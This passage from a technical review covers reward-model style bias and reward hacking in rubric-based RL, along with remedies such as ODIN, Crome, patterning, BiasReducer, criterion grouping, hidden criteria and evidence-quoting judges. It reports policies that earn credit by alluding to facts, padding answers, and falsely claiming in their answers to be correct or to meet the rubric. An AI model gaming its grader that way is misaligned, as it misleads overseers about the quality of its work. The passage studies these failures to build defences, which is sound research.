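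The styles are equally limited. RM-Bench varies only length and markdown. SciStyleBench includes confidence and grand claims, but a policy in training can find a style that neither benchmark covers.

Real work can also have flaws throughout the text. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) describes AI models that wrote legal judgments for a Polish qualifying exam. None of the judgments was consistent, logically sound and based on the right provisions, but they were so polished that even the human jury at first thought they looked legally valid. To build a conflict test from such work, experts would have to find the flaws before anyone could grade the AI judge.

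## Reward models trained to ignore style

A reward model usually picks up its preference for style from its training data. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) cites figures showing that the longer answer is preferred 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Longer answers are often better, so some of this preference is justified, but training can turn a mild tendency into a near-rule. When the reward model can't distinguish the answers' quality by their content, it may give the longer one a 60% chance of winning, which matches the data. A system that keeps the higher-scoring answer will then pick the longer one in every such case.

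*ODIN* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) measured the effect on a test set in which people had preferred the longer answer in 66% of pairs. An ordinary reward model agreed with them 86.8% of the time when they preferred the longer answer, but only 39.3% of the time when they preferred the shorter one.

### ODIN's separate scores for quality and length

ODIN was an early attempt to remove this bias during training. Instead of one number per answer, ODIN's last layer produces two, a quality score r_Q and a length score r_L, and training fits their sum to the recorded choices. A penalty then pushes the two apart:

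|correlation of r_Q with length| − correlation of r_L with length.

The penalty reaches its minimum of −1 when the quality score has no correlation with length and the length score has a perfect positive correlation with it. The length score can then account for the labellers' preference for long answers, so the quality score doesn't have to. Another penalty discourages the two scores from relying on the same parts of the representation. The developer discards the length score before reinforcement learning and uses the quality score as the reward.

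On the test set, the rank correlation between reward and length (Kendall's tau) fell from 0.42 to 0.01, while accuracy fell only from 70.1% to 69.2%. A small loss in accuracy is expected, because length helps predict the choices in data where the longer answer usually wins.

ODIN was still biased towards longer answers, though. It agreed with people 82.4% of the time when they preferred the longer answer and 45.4% when they preferred the shorter one. These figures imply that it picked the longer answer in about 73% of pairs, compared with 78% for the ordinary model and 66% for people. The near-zero correlation with length is misleading because it pools answers to different requests, and a reward model can show no correlation overall while still favouring the longer of two answers to the same request.

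### Crome's counterfactual pairs

ODIN removes one feature that its designers named in advance. Crome, a method from Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, instead starts from the attributes that should matter, so nobody has to list the ones that shouldn't. Take the request "Why does ice float on water?" and two answers from an ordinary preference dataset:

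> A: Water expands as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it.
>
> B: Ice floats because it is light.

A language model first names the attributes that decide quality for this request, perhaps accuracy and depth of explanation. It then changes one attribute at a time, making a good answer worse or a weak one better:

- **Accuracy lowered in A:** "Water contracts as it freezes, so ice is less dense than the water around it." The training label says that A is better.
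- **Explanation improved in B:** "Ice floats because it is light for its size. Water expands as it freezes, so a block of ice weighs less than the same volume of water." The label says that this version is better than B.

The two versions of A have almost the same length and wording, so only the error can explain the label. In the pair made from B, however, the better version is also several times as long, so a reward model could learn from it that length is good.

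Crome counters this by attaching the same two versions of B to an unrelated request, such as "How do I renew my passport?" Neither text helps, so the correct verdict is a tie. If p is the reward model's probability that the long version wins, the loss for a tie is

−½[ln p + ln(1 − p)],

which is lowest at p = ½, when the two scores are equal. Any extra credit for length now makes the fit worse. Crome gives original pairs such as A and B the same treatment. Before the final training run, it keeps mainly the new pairs that an ordinarily trained reward model gets wrong or is unsure about.

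Ties made from paraphrases, like those in reWordBench's training method, depend on a rewriter that leaves the content unchanged. Crome's ties avoid that problem because the texts don't change. But a reward model could learn to recognise irrelevant answers and score them all alike, while still rewarding length when both answers are on topic. Only tests with relevant answers can rule this out.

Srivastava and colleagues compared Crome with ordinary training and with RRM, an earlier method that also mixes in answers to other requests. With Gemma 2 9B as the base model and Gemini 2.0 Flash writing the new pairs, average accuracy on RewardBench was 81.2% for ordinary training, 82.5% for RRM and 87.8% for Crome. Most of Crome's gain came from safety and reasoning, and it was slightly worse than ordinary training on the easier chat pairs. Crome did best on 21 of the 23 kinds of altered input in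 reWordBench.

A repeat of the experiment, with the open model Gemma 3 27B writing the pairs, makes it possible to compare the size of the drop:

| Training | RewardBench | reWordBench | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.6% | 60.0% | 20.6 points |
| RRM | 82.5% | 64.7% | 17.9 points |
| Crome | 85.2% | 67.9% | 17.3 points |

Crome lost less accuracy than the ordinary model when the inputs were altered, so it had become more robust, but its drop was nearly the same as RRM's. Most of Crome's lead over RRM on the altered inputs was already present on the original ones. This suggests that its advantage over RRM comes more from being a better reward model in general than from being less sensitive to style.

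Srivastava and colleagues also tried another kind of tie, in which a model rewrote the worse answer with the better answer's content but kept the worse answer's style. These ties worked best on reWordBench, which tests robustness, while the ties with unrelated requests worked best on RewardBench, which tests ordinary accuracy. A developer who looked only at RewardBench would have rejected the more robust version.

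### Reweighting the training pairs

Wang and colleagues change how much each existing training pair counts rather than adding new pairs. Their method, patterning, uses susceptibilities. The susceptibility of a test result to a training pair is the rate at which the result would change if that pair had slightly more weight in training.

Retraining the model once for every pair would be far too expensive, so Wang and colleagues estimate susceptibilities from small random changes to a trained network. Loss measures how badly a network fits a set of pairs. Across many slightly different versions of the network,

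susceptibility = −covariance(test loss, loss on the pair − average training loss).

If the versions that fit a certain pair well tend to do badly on the test, the susceptibility is positive, and giving the pair more weight should raise the test loss. The whole method has six steps:

1. Train a reward model normally, here Gemma 2 9B on 74,508 preference pairs.
2. Sample many nearby versions of its weights that still fit the data well.
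3. Calculate each pair's effect on the losses for RM-Bench's Easy, Normal and Hard splits.
4. Choose a target. The main one raises the Easy loss and lowers the other two.
5. Solve for the smallest changes in the pairs' weights that should reach the target.
6. Train a new reward model with those weights.

The researchers deliberately raised the loss on Easy pairs because style points to the better answer in those pairs, so a model that stops using style loses a useful cue. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights. For these, the researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers, which trains the model against the recorded choice.

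The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five training runs. The finer target treats each RM-Bench subject separately.

| Training data | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench average | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Main target | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Finer target | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

With the main target, Hard accuracy rose by 14.2 points and Easy accuracy fell by 14.0. The gap between the two splits shrank from 45 points to 17, so style now has much less influence, but the model is no better at judging content. The finer target raised the RM-Bench average by 1.7 points but lowered the RewardBench 2 score by 4.3. Wang and colleagues used RM-Bench both to set the target and to measure the result, so the losses on RewardBench 2 are probably a better guide to performance on unfamiliar data,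 although they also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing their settings.

The averages hide large differences between subjects. The main target had almost no effect in code, but in chat it brought Easy and Hard accuracy to nearly the same level, 65.5% and 65.9%. This may not mean the style bias is gone, because accuracy was higher, at 74.3%, when both answers had the same style. Perhaps the model now favours the plainer answer in some pairs and the more elaborate one in others, and the two errors cancel in the averages. The shortened answers may also have lost some content, which would make comparisons between styles harder.

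The worst side effect was on safety questions that a model should answer instead of refusing, where accuracy on Easy pairs fell from 96.3% to 52.2%. Each weight belongs to a particular training pair, so Wang and colleagues could look for the pairs responsible. They found 2,112 pairs in which the rejected answer was a short refusal and the preferred one was at least twice as long. Patterning had cut the average weight of these pairs to 0.27 and reversed the labels of 27% of them, in effect teaching the model to prefer some refusals. Setting their weights back to 1 reduced the drop in accuracy from 44 points to 13 without reducing the gain on Hard pairs.

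Calculating the susceptibilities took about 2,000 hours on B200 chips. The same weights also raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points on the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and by 13.6 points on the 27-billion-parameter version. On Llama 3.1 8B the gain was only 2.8 points, so a developer with a different base model might have to repeat the calculation.

### Bias inside the judge

In *Inside the Unfair Judge*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for bias in the hidden representations of three open judge models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. Without changing the facts in the answers, they added cues such as a few extra phrases or a note that 87% of reviewers had found the answer unhelpful. They then compared the judge's representation of each answer with and without the cue.

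In Llama 3.1 8B, the judge studied most closely, each type of cue shifted the representation mainly along three to five directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. The directions for different cues partly overlapped, and the shifts became easier to tell apart in later layers.

Xu and colleagues tested whether these directions affect the score by changing the representation while the judge was running. Adding the direction for a harmful cue to a clean answer lowered its score, as the cue itself had done. Random changes of the same size had much smaller effects. Subtracting the direction from an answer that contained the cue removed 52% to 62% of the gap between its scores and those of the clean version, depending on the cue. Having a language model rewrite the answer neutrally removed only 9% to 15% of the gap.

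This is good evidence that the directions influence verdicts, but weaker evidence that the correction is a practical remedy. The researchers tested it on answers whose scores the cue had already lowered, and in deployment nobody would know which answers those were. They did not tell the rewriting model which cue to look for, whereas deleting the sentence about reviewers would have removed that cue completely. The three corrected cues concerned sources, other people's opinions and how carefully someone had revised the answer, not length or layout. The researchers counted a score as corrected if it moved closer to the judge's score for the clean answer, which may itself have been wrong. Xu and colleagues call the intervention a causal probe and do not propose it as a debiasing method.

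The directions may be more useful for flagging answers whose scores a cue would lower. On three benchmarks left out of training, a simple predictor based on them identified these answers with an AUC of 0.82, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A language model that read only the text reached 0.63.

Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, turn a similar idea into a remedy for reward models. BiasReducer estimates the direction C in which the hidden representation moves as an attribute such as length increases. It then edits w, the final weights of an explicit reward model, to reduce their dependence on that direction:

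w′ = w − λ × (w·C / C·C) × C.

At λ = 1, moving the representation along C no longer changes the score. The method sets λ separately for each attribute, within a limit on how much accuracy the model may lose on ordinary preference pairs. For a new dataset, it uses the answers and their scores to select which attributes to correct, and does not require labels showing which answers are better. The rest of the network stays the same.

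Across five reward models, average accuracy on RM-Bench's Hard split rose from 52.5% to 60.8%. On a conflict test built from Arena votes, it rose from 32.8% to 50.8%, a large gain but still about chance. The main results leave out the Easy split, so it is unclear from them whether accuracy fell there, as it did with patterning.

### Results after selection and training

All the results so far come from fixed sets of answers. Only some of the remedies have also been tested with a system that selects or trains for high scores. One of these is the method in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025), which is another way to remove length bias during training.

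| Remedy | Optimisation against the corrected score | Separate check on quality |
|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Reinforcement learning | GPT-4, people and benchmarks with answer keys |
| Crome | Best-of-n, up to 32 candidates | GPT-4 and a mathematics answer key |
| Patterning | None | None |
| Steering inside judges | None | None |
| BiasReducer | Best-of-n, up to 256 candidates, and reinforcement learning | Claude Sonnet 5 |
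| Information-theoretic debiasing | Reinforcement learning | Benchmarks and ArenaHard |

*ODIN* trained Vicuna 7B, a chat model from 2023, with two reinforcement learning algorithms. GPT-4 compared the trained policies' answers with the original model's. Since GPT-4 also tended to favour length, the researchers compared policies whose answers had the same average length. At every average length from 210 tokens upwards, ODIN's policies scored higher than those trained with an ordinary reward model, even though the latter had extra tuning and length penalties. Eight students also preferred ODIN's answers in comparisons at similar lengths, each covering 60 requests. Scores on knowledge and reasoning benchmarks hardly changed. This is a small study of an old model, but it checked quality in more independent ways than most of its successors.

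The evidence for Crome comes from best-of-n selection. With four candidates per request, GPT-4 preferred Crome's pick to the ordinary reward model's in 28% of cases and the ordinary model's in 14%, with ties in the rest. With 32 candidates, the figures were 45% and 22%. Leaving out the ties, Crome won 67% of the time in both settings, so its advantage stayed the same under stronger selection. Srivastava and colleagues also found that Crome chose correct solutions more often on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. That result is more convincing than GPT-4's preference, because style doesn't affect whether a solution matches the answer key.

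The information-theoretic method lowered the correlation between reward and length on RM-Bench to 0.468, which was the lowest of the methods compared but still substantial. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* reports that training on the corrected reward did not harm the policies' reasoning or knowledge.

BiasReducer provides the most recent test of training. Liu and colleagues trained two small policies against a reward model based on Mistral 7B, before and after the edit, and Claude Sonnet 5 graded the answers:

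| Policy | Reward used in training | Quality (1–10) | Unnecessary verbosity | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | None | 4.24 | 0.53 | 274 |
| Qwen3 4B | Original | 4.29 | 0.74 | 331 |
| Qwen3 4B | Edited | 4.53 | 0.58 | 285 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | None | 3.85 | 0.66 | 301 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Original | 4.02 | 0.70 | 318 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Edited | 4.01 | 0.55 | 291 |

Training with the original reward made Qwen's answers 57 words longer on average, with almost no gain in quality. Training with the edited reward improved quality more and increased length much less. Llama's quality was the same under both rewards, but its answers were shorter with the edited one. Sycophancy, the habit of flattering users or agreeing with them too readily, also fell in both models. The edited reward seems to have removed padding without lowering quality, though only one model judge scored the answers.

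However, removing one bias can strengthen another. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.2 3B with a penalty on every token. At the strongest setting, average length fell from 204 tokens to 170, and accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, stayed the same. But the model's stated confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on TriviaQA, where it had to write the answer itself, fell from 56% to 41%. A developer who tracked only length and MMLU would have missed both changes, neither of which occurred when training used no penalty. Lamparth and colleagues explain that penalising length discourages hedging, and reward models tend to reward a confident tone. Shorter answers may also have left less room for reasoning, so overconfidence may not have caused the drop in accuracy.

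Lamparth and colleagues also prove that scores on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out such a substitution, even if the true quality of every answer is known. They keep the reward model, the correction and the test the same and vary only the policy at the start of training. Depending on that policy, the correction can succeed, succeed while strengthening another bias, replace one bias with another, or remove something useful, all with identical test results. The gains that patterning and BiasReducer made on RM-Bench therefore cannot rule out a substitution either.

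A survey of 30 published remedies found none with enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving the problem elsewhere. In a retest, one length correction cut the overall correlation between reward and length on AlpacaEval from 0.32 to 0.04. But among answers to the same request, the correction made four leading reward models favour shorter answers, and in three of them the new correlation was stronger than the old one. The survey recommends selecting or training with at least two different starting policies, and reporting changes in length, confidence and sycophancy alongside correctness.

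The effect of a correction also depends on its strength and on how long training lasts. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) describes a reward for mathematics that favoured short answers. Without correction, the policy's answers became 35% shorter during training. With progressively stronger corrections, the change in length was −4%, +13% and +34%, so the full correction pushed the policy towards longer answers instead. The policy trained with the full correction reached 29.2% on the 2026 AIME, the highest score in the study, but finished at 16.2%, below its starting score of 21.2%.

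## Training models against content rubrics

The remedies so far are meant to keep style from affecting the verdict, but the judge still decides one broad question, whether an answer is good. A rubric replaces that question with a list of narrower, weighted criteria, such as whether an answer mentions a particular drug interaction. A judge model checks each criterion separately, and the training system combines the results into a reward. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) distinguishes fixed principles that apply to every request from rubrics written for a single request. Most of the experiments below use single-request rubrics.

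### How criteria become a reward

A common formula is

reward = (weight of desirable criteria met + weight of undesirable criteria avoided) / total weight.

Suppose someone writes, "I take warfarin. Can I take ibuprofen for a headache?" An illustrative rubric has four criteria. The answer should warn that the combination raises the risk of bleeding (weight 4), name paracetamol as the usual alternative (2) and list three signs of bleeding (2). It should not make a false medical claim (−2). The weights total 10, ignoring the minus sign.

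| Answer | Warning | Paracetamol | Three signs | False claim | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain, correct sentences | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.8 |
| The same, with headings and a friendly opening | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0.8 |
| Adds the signs of bleeding | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | 1.0 |
| Adds the signs and a false claim | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 0.8 |
| Gives the signs but leaves out the warning | No | Yes | Yes | No | 0.6 |

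The main hope behind content rubrics is that headings and friendliness will earn no reward, because no criterion mentions them. A judge that only has to check whether an answer names paracetamol has less room to reward polish than one that has to pick the better answer overall. Developers can also see which criteria contributed to the reward.

The reward can still be wrong if the judge misapplies the rubric or the rubric omits something that matters. For example, a judge might award the two points for listing three signs to an answer that only tells the user to "watch for signs of bleeding". An answer that meets every criterion and then adds a thousand words of unrequested advice still gets a reward of 1.0 from a judge that applies the rubric correctly, because the rubric doesn't cover relevance or length.

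### A weak and a strong training judge

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI studied both problems in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (May 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical prompts and separately on 19,806 science prompts. For each subject, they used GPT-4o-mini to supply the reward in one run and GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger and more expensive judge, in another, keeping the runs otherwise the same. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the answers against the same rubrics as reference judges, but their grades did not affect training.

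On answers from the untrained policy, the strong training judge agreed with the majority of the reference judges on 92% of criteria in both medicine and science. The weak judge agreed on 83% in medicine and 76% in science.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but had not at the previous check. They calculated the weighted share of these newly credited criteria that all three reference judges rejected.

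| Training judge | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini (weak) | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (strong) | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the weak judge's medical run, nearly two thirds of the new credit was for things none of the reference judges accepted. Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed a similar rise, so the problem was not limited to very small models.

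The 65% applies only to new credit. Under the reference judges, the medical policy's reward rose from 0.25 to about 0.38 by step 250 and was still 0.36 at step 450. Most of the early improvement was therefore real and lasted. The second half of training brought no further improvement, although the training judge's scores kept rising.

A separate test on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, showed much the same pattern. The policy trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200. The published scores imply that it had lost 19% of its gain by step 450, though Mahmoud and colleagues put the loss at 25%. The policy trained with the strong judge improved until about step 350 and then kept nearly all of its gain.

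The reference judges sometimes disagree with human experts. On a set of answers graded by medical and science experts, they scored 79 to 81 on macro-F1, a measure out of 100 that gives passes and failures equal importance. GPT-OSS-120B, the strong training judge, did as well with a score of 80, and GPT-4o-mini, the weak one, was only about five points behind at 75 to 76. But those answers came from older GPT-4 models, which had not learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's mistakes.

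The mistakes were mostly about content rather than polish. Mahmoud and colleagues classified 53,447 cases in which a judge wrongly gave credit. In 36% of them, the judge accepted part of a criterion as the whole, such as two signs of bleeding when the criterion required three. In another 35%, it credited something the answer only implied or left unsupported, and in 29% it accepted a related idea or a mention of the general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the three types occurred in nearly the same proportions. Even if a rubric stops a policy from earning reward with a confident tone, the policy may therefore learn to earn it by alluding to the right facts without fully stating them.

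### When the judge applies the rubric correctly

Training with a stronger judge did not solve the whole problem. On the medical prompts, the three reference judges compared the policy trained by the strong judge with the original model. They preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they did not.

They also rated both models' answers from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The last column gives the change when Mahmoud and colleagues repeated the comparison on HealthBench.

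| Quality | Original | Trained | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Only completeness clearly improved. The strong training judge still helped. In a separate comparison graded by GPT-5.4, overall quality fell by 0.95 points in medicine and 0.31 in science, compared with 2.26 and 1.65 under the weak judge. But even the best of the four runs produced a policy that lost to its original model more often than it won.

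Mahmoud and colleagues suspect the rubrics. They classified 12,956 criteria by what each asks the judge to check, and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded including something. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults. Multiplying each category's weight by the change in how often the policy met its criteria gives a rough breakdown of where the higher rubric score came from:

| What the criteria ask for | Share of weight | Met before → after training | Contribution to the rise | Correlation with length |
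|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts to include | 70.6% | 24.1% → 38.5% | 10.2 points | 0.47 |
| Safety advice to include | 8.4% | 25.6% → 60.4% | 2.9 points | 0.42 |
| Style and communication | 11.3% | 54.2% → 59.9% | 0.6 points | 0.11 |
| Errors and other faults to avoid | 8.6% | 51.6% → 49.6% | −0.2 points | −0.01 |

Meanwhile, the average answer grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778. This makes sense if each extra fact or disclaimer can earn points and is unlikely to lose any.

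### Whether removing style criteria would help

Judging by the table, deleting the style criteria might change little. They accounted for only about 5% of the rise in the rubric score. The criteria that correlated most strongly with longer answers were those about facts and safety, which most people would call substance. Training a policy on those alone would still encourage longer answers.

Deleting style criteria could even backfire, because some of them require brevity. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a rubric for a question about the age at which children typically get nursemaid's elbow, a common injury. Two of its 16 criteria require a short, focused answer. Others require a section with a particular title, a numbered list of anatomical factors, and two synonyms for the injury that each appear at least twice. Sorting a rubric into style and content can also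 be hard. The title and synonym criteria, for example, mention medical terms but mainly check wording and layout.

No published experiment appears to train two policies on rubrics that differ only in whether they include style criteria. The closest is a control in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), which gave formatting criteria zero weight. It also removed duplicates, tripled the weight of critical criteria and penalised needless medical tests, so it can't isolate the effect of style. The policy trained with these changes did no better on a separate set of physician-written criteria, scoring 25.3 compared with 26.0 under the original weights.

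The evidence from Mahmoud and colleagues is correlational for a similar reason. They compared answers to the same prompt at different points in training, which rules out differences in difficulty between prompts. But rubric scores, length and the number of claims all rose together during training, and the researchers didn't vary the rubric to see whether length and the number of claims would change with it. Each setting also had only one training run. They say that reweighting the criteria and adding more penalties could test the explanation.

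### Whether judging without a rubric is a fair standard

The 78.4% figure also depends on how reliable the reference judges are without a rubric, since model judges have their own style preferences. The usual preference for longer answers can't explain this result, because each of the three judges preferred the original model, whose answers were shorter, on 68% to 73% of prompts.

However, the "rubric-free" prompt still gave the judges a general rubric. They had to rate completeness, correctness, concision, relevance and safety separately before giving an overall rating, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. This rubric favoured concise answers, while the policy had been trained on detailed rubrics that mostly rewarded coverage, so some disagreement was almost inevitable.

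The correctness rating also depended on the number of errors rather than the error rate. One or two minor errors meant a 5 and five or more meant a 1, so an answer that tripled in length with the same error rate would score lower. This may explain the lower rating, because as a policy met more of the criteria for including things, its answers to the same prompt contained more incorrect claims (correlation 0.20), but the share of its claims that were incorrect hardly changed (−0.01). Counting errors is reasonable in medicine, where a patient may act on any one of them, but the lower rating doesn't necessarily mean that the policy became more error-prone.

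*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* shows how much the choice of judge can matter. It trained Qwen3-4B on rubrics in four subjects, then had two judges without rubrics compare each trained policy with the original model. The table shows how often each judge preferred the original.

| Subject | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | GPT-5.6-luna |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 65.7% | 93.6% |
| Science | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | 24.3% | 44.9% |
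| Writing | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In science, the two judges reached nearly opposite conclusions, so at least one of them is a poor guide to quality. Their agreement in medicine is more persuasive because scores on physician-written criteria left out of training support it. These criteria include whether an answer states an emergency referral clearly. The policy's score on them fell from 54.1 to 26.0 during training, though a model judge did the scoring. Its accuracy on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions with an answer key, fell only from 65.2% to 62.6%, and a larger version's accuracy barely changed. The policy seems to have kept most of its medical knowledge while getting worse at giving advice.

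### Remedies and how researchers tested them

The proposed remedies act on different parts of the process.

| Remedy | What it changes | Used in training? | Check on the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grouping criteria | How points add up | Yes | Physician-written criteria, applied by a model |
| Hiding some criteria | Which criteria count at each step | Yes | A stronger judge, with different rubrics |
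| Requiring quoted evidence | When the judge may give credit | No | Regrading of finished answers |
| Revising criteria | Their wording and weights | Yes | Answer labels and GPT-5.5 |
| Detecting hacking | Nothing directly | Alongside it | Runs with a known bias |

### Grouping criteria

In the warfarin example, an answer without the crucial warning still scores 0.6. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes much of the damage to this kind of compensation. The researchers edited 300 answers from the untrained model and measured the change in reward. Naming one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points on average, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

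The remedy is to group related criteria and give credit for a group only when the answer meets every criterion in it. The plain answer and the longer one with a false claim both scored 0.8 under the sum. If the warning and the absence of false claims form one group (weight 6), and paracetamol and the signs of bleeding form another (weight 4), the plain answer earns 0.6 and the longer one earns 0.4.

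Grouping the original criteria without rewording them raised the policy's score on the physician-written criteria from 26.0 to 34.9. The full method, ProRubric, scored 36.8. It also rewrites each group as a single description and adds a condition, such as delaying urgent care, that cancels the group's credit. A version of ordinary training that made answers 42% shorter scored only 27.1. Correcting for length would therefore have made the answers look less padded without fixing most of the problem.

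As an intervention, this is stronger evidence about cause than the correlations. But it doesn't show that groups have to be scored all-or-nothing, since giving partial credit for each group worked about as well (36.3), as did asking the judge for one score on the whole list (36.7). None of the versions came close to the untrained model's 54.1. The untrained model met fewer of the detailed criteria, so the researchers describe this as a trade-off between coverage and appropriate advice. The scores for the groups are still added together, and ProRubric's answers were more than three times as long as the untrained model's.

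*Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which a response that fails any essential criterion gets zero reward, however well it meets the additional criteria. A separate rule also gives zero reward for a few severe presentation faults, such as endless repetition, instead of counting them in the weighted sum.

### Hiding criteria at random

Yang and colleagues kept the same rubric but hid a random 30% or 50% of its criteria at each training step. A trick that satisfies one criterion, such as opening every answer with a summary, then earns a reward only some of the time. An answer that is better in many ways should score well whichever criteria remain.

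These experiments use GRPO, a training algorithm in which the policy writes several answers to each request and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. The grader therefore applies the same reduced rubric to every answer in a group. Otherwise, an answer could earn a higher reward just because its criteria were easier.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked the answers on HealthBench-Hard and ResearchQA. The table compares ordinary training with training that hides half the criteria. Each arrow runs from the best score during training to the average score over steps 400 to 600.

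| Policy | Test | Full rubric | Half hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | HealthBench-Hard | 31.2 → 28.2 | 31.5 → 30.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | ResearchQA | 67.5 → 50.4 | 69.8 → 57.4 |
| Qwen3-4B | HealthBench-Hard | 27.9 → 23.2 | 28.8 → 26.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | ResearchQA | 63.2 → 41.6 | 63.4 → 43.7 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | HealthBench-Hard | 19.8 → 16.3 | 19.8 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | ResearchQA | 50.3 → 34.4 | 52.3 → 37.8 |

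Hiding criteria slowed the decline but did not stop it, and the best scores with and without hiding were usually close. A developer who could recognise the peak and stop there would do better training on the full rubric than training to the end with half of it hidden. The method is most useful when the developer cannot afford to check progress with a stronger judge.

The medical results are also fragile. The largest gain on HealthBench-Hard, 3.0 points for Qwen3-4B, comes from one of two runs with the same settings. The other run averaged 23.1, slightly below the 23.2 from ordinary training. Most other settings had only one run, so the gains of a point or two could be chance. The 7-point gain on ResearchQA is less likely to be chance.

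Many rubrics contain redundant criteria, which weakens the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has a 50% chance of being hidden, all three are hidden only 12.5% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore grouped criteria with similar wording and hid each group as a unit. This improved the late scores by another 0.8 to 2.8 points. The 2.8 again comes from Qwen3-4B in medicine, where comparing the two earlier runs instead would show a loss of 1.1 points.

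Training with more weight on the criteria that best separated a group's answers led to a score of 27.0 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 28.2 when the rubric was left unchanged. Perhaps the policy was learning to exploit those criteria.

### Requiring evidence for credit

Judges sometimes give an answer credit for content it doesn't contain. In *MetaRubric*, Fan and Yoon (2026) took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that satisfied it. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit 82.0% of the time, and GPT-5.4-mini 69.8%. When GPT-5.5 deleted only generic statements and kept the required content, they gave credit 93.1% and 95.0% of the time, respectively. Some deletions may have been incomplete, but the test suggests that the judges often failed to notice missing content even when they had a specific fact to look for.

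A policy can learn to exploit a grader by claiming that its answers are correct. *OPD Before RL* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for training on science rubrics. In one, the model first imitated complete answers from a stronger model that had the rubric and instructions to maximise its score. After the imitating model had gone through 600 steps of reinforcement learning, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of its answers for claiming to be correct or to meet the rubric. One answer claimed to be at least 7,000 words long and to contain a full derivation. It received a perfect score even though it didn't give the derivation.

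The researchers had the same judge regrade the flagged answers, with new instructions to quote the text that supported each credit and to ignore an answer's claims about itself. The policy's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404. A program then checked the quotations, but this accounted for only about 4% of the drop. Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions, which is encouraging because they take little effort to add. It is unclear how much came from requiring quotations and how much from warning the judge about empty claims.

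The other policy had learned by matching the stronger model's word probabilities while writing its own answers. Its score fell only from 0.894 to 0.889, but the search flagged just 1.7% of its answers and the rest kept their original scores. GPT-4o-mini provided a better comparison by applying the stricter rules to every answer in a held-out set. Matching word probabilities still scored higher than the first method, by 0.735 to 0.682 with a 3-billion-parameter policy and 0.829 to 0.815 with a 7-billion-parameter one.

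Wang and colleagues used the stricter grading only to check finished answers, so their results don't show what a policy would learn if trained with that grading as its reward. A quotation proves only that a claim is present, so a policy could still earn credit by making false statements that the judge fails to recognise as false, or by adding more quotable material.

### Revising the rubric as the policy changes

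MetaRubric builds an evidence requirement into the reward. The judge gives three scores for each criterion, and the credit is the lowest:

credit = min(satisfaction, coverage, support).

Satisfaction is whether the answer fulfils the criterion, coverage is whether it contains the required information, and support is whether the available evidence backs it up. If the criterion is to list three signs of bleeding, an answer that only mentions "signs of bleeding" should score low on coverage and therefore get little credit. Fan and Yoon also reduce the total reward if the answer is irrelevant, incoherent or padded, so they address padding by adding a check on presentation.

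After each stage of training, the method increases the weight of groups of criteria that the policy fails more often than average. It also rewrites unclear criteria. For example, "considers the patient's location" could become "asks for the patient's location", so that a remark about regional differences no longer earns credit. Shan and Shao warn that criteria which change with a policy can drift from their original purpose. Fan and Yoon try to prevent this by accepting a revision only if it meets two conditions: it makes the judge agree more closely with a panel of reference judges on held-out answers, and a separate review finds that the requirement has not changed.

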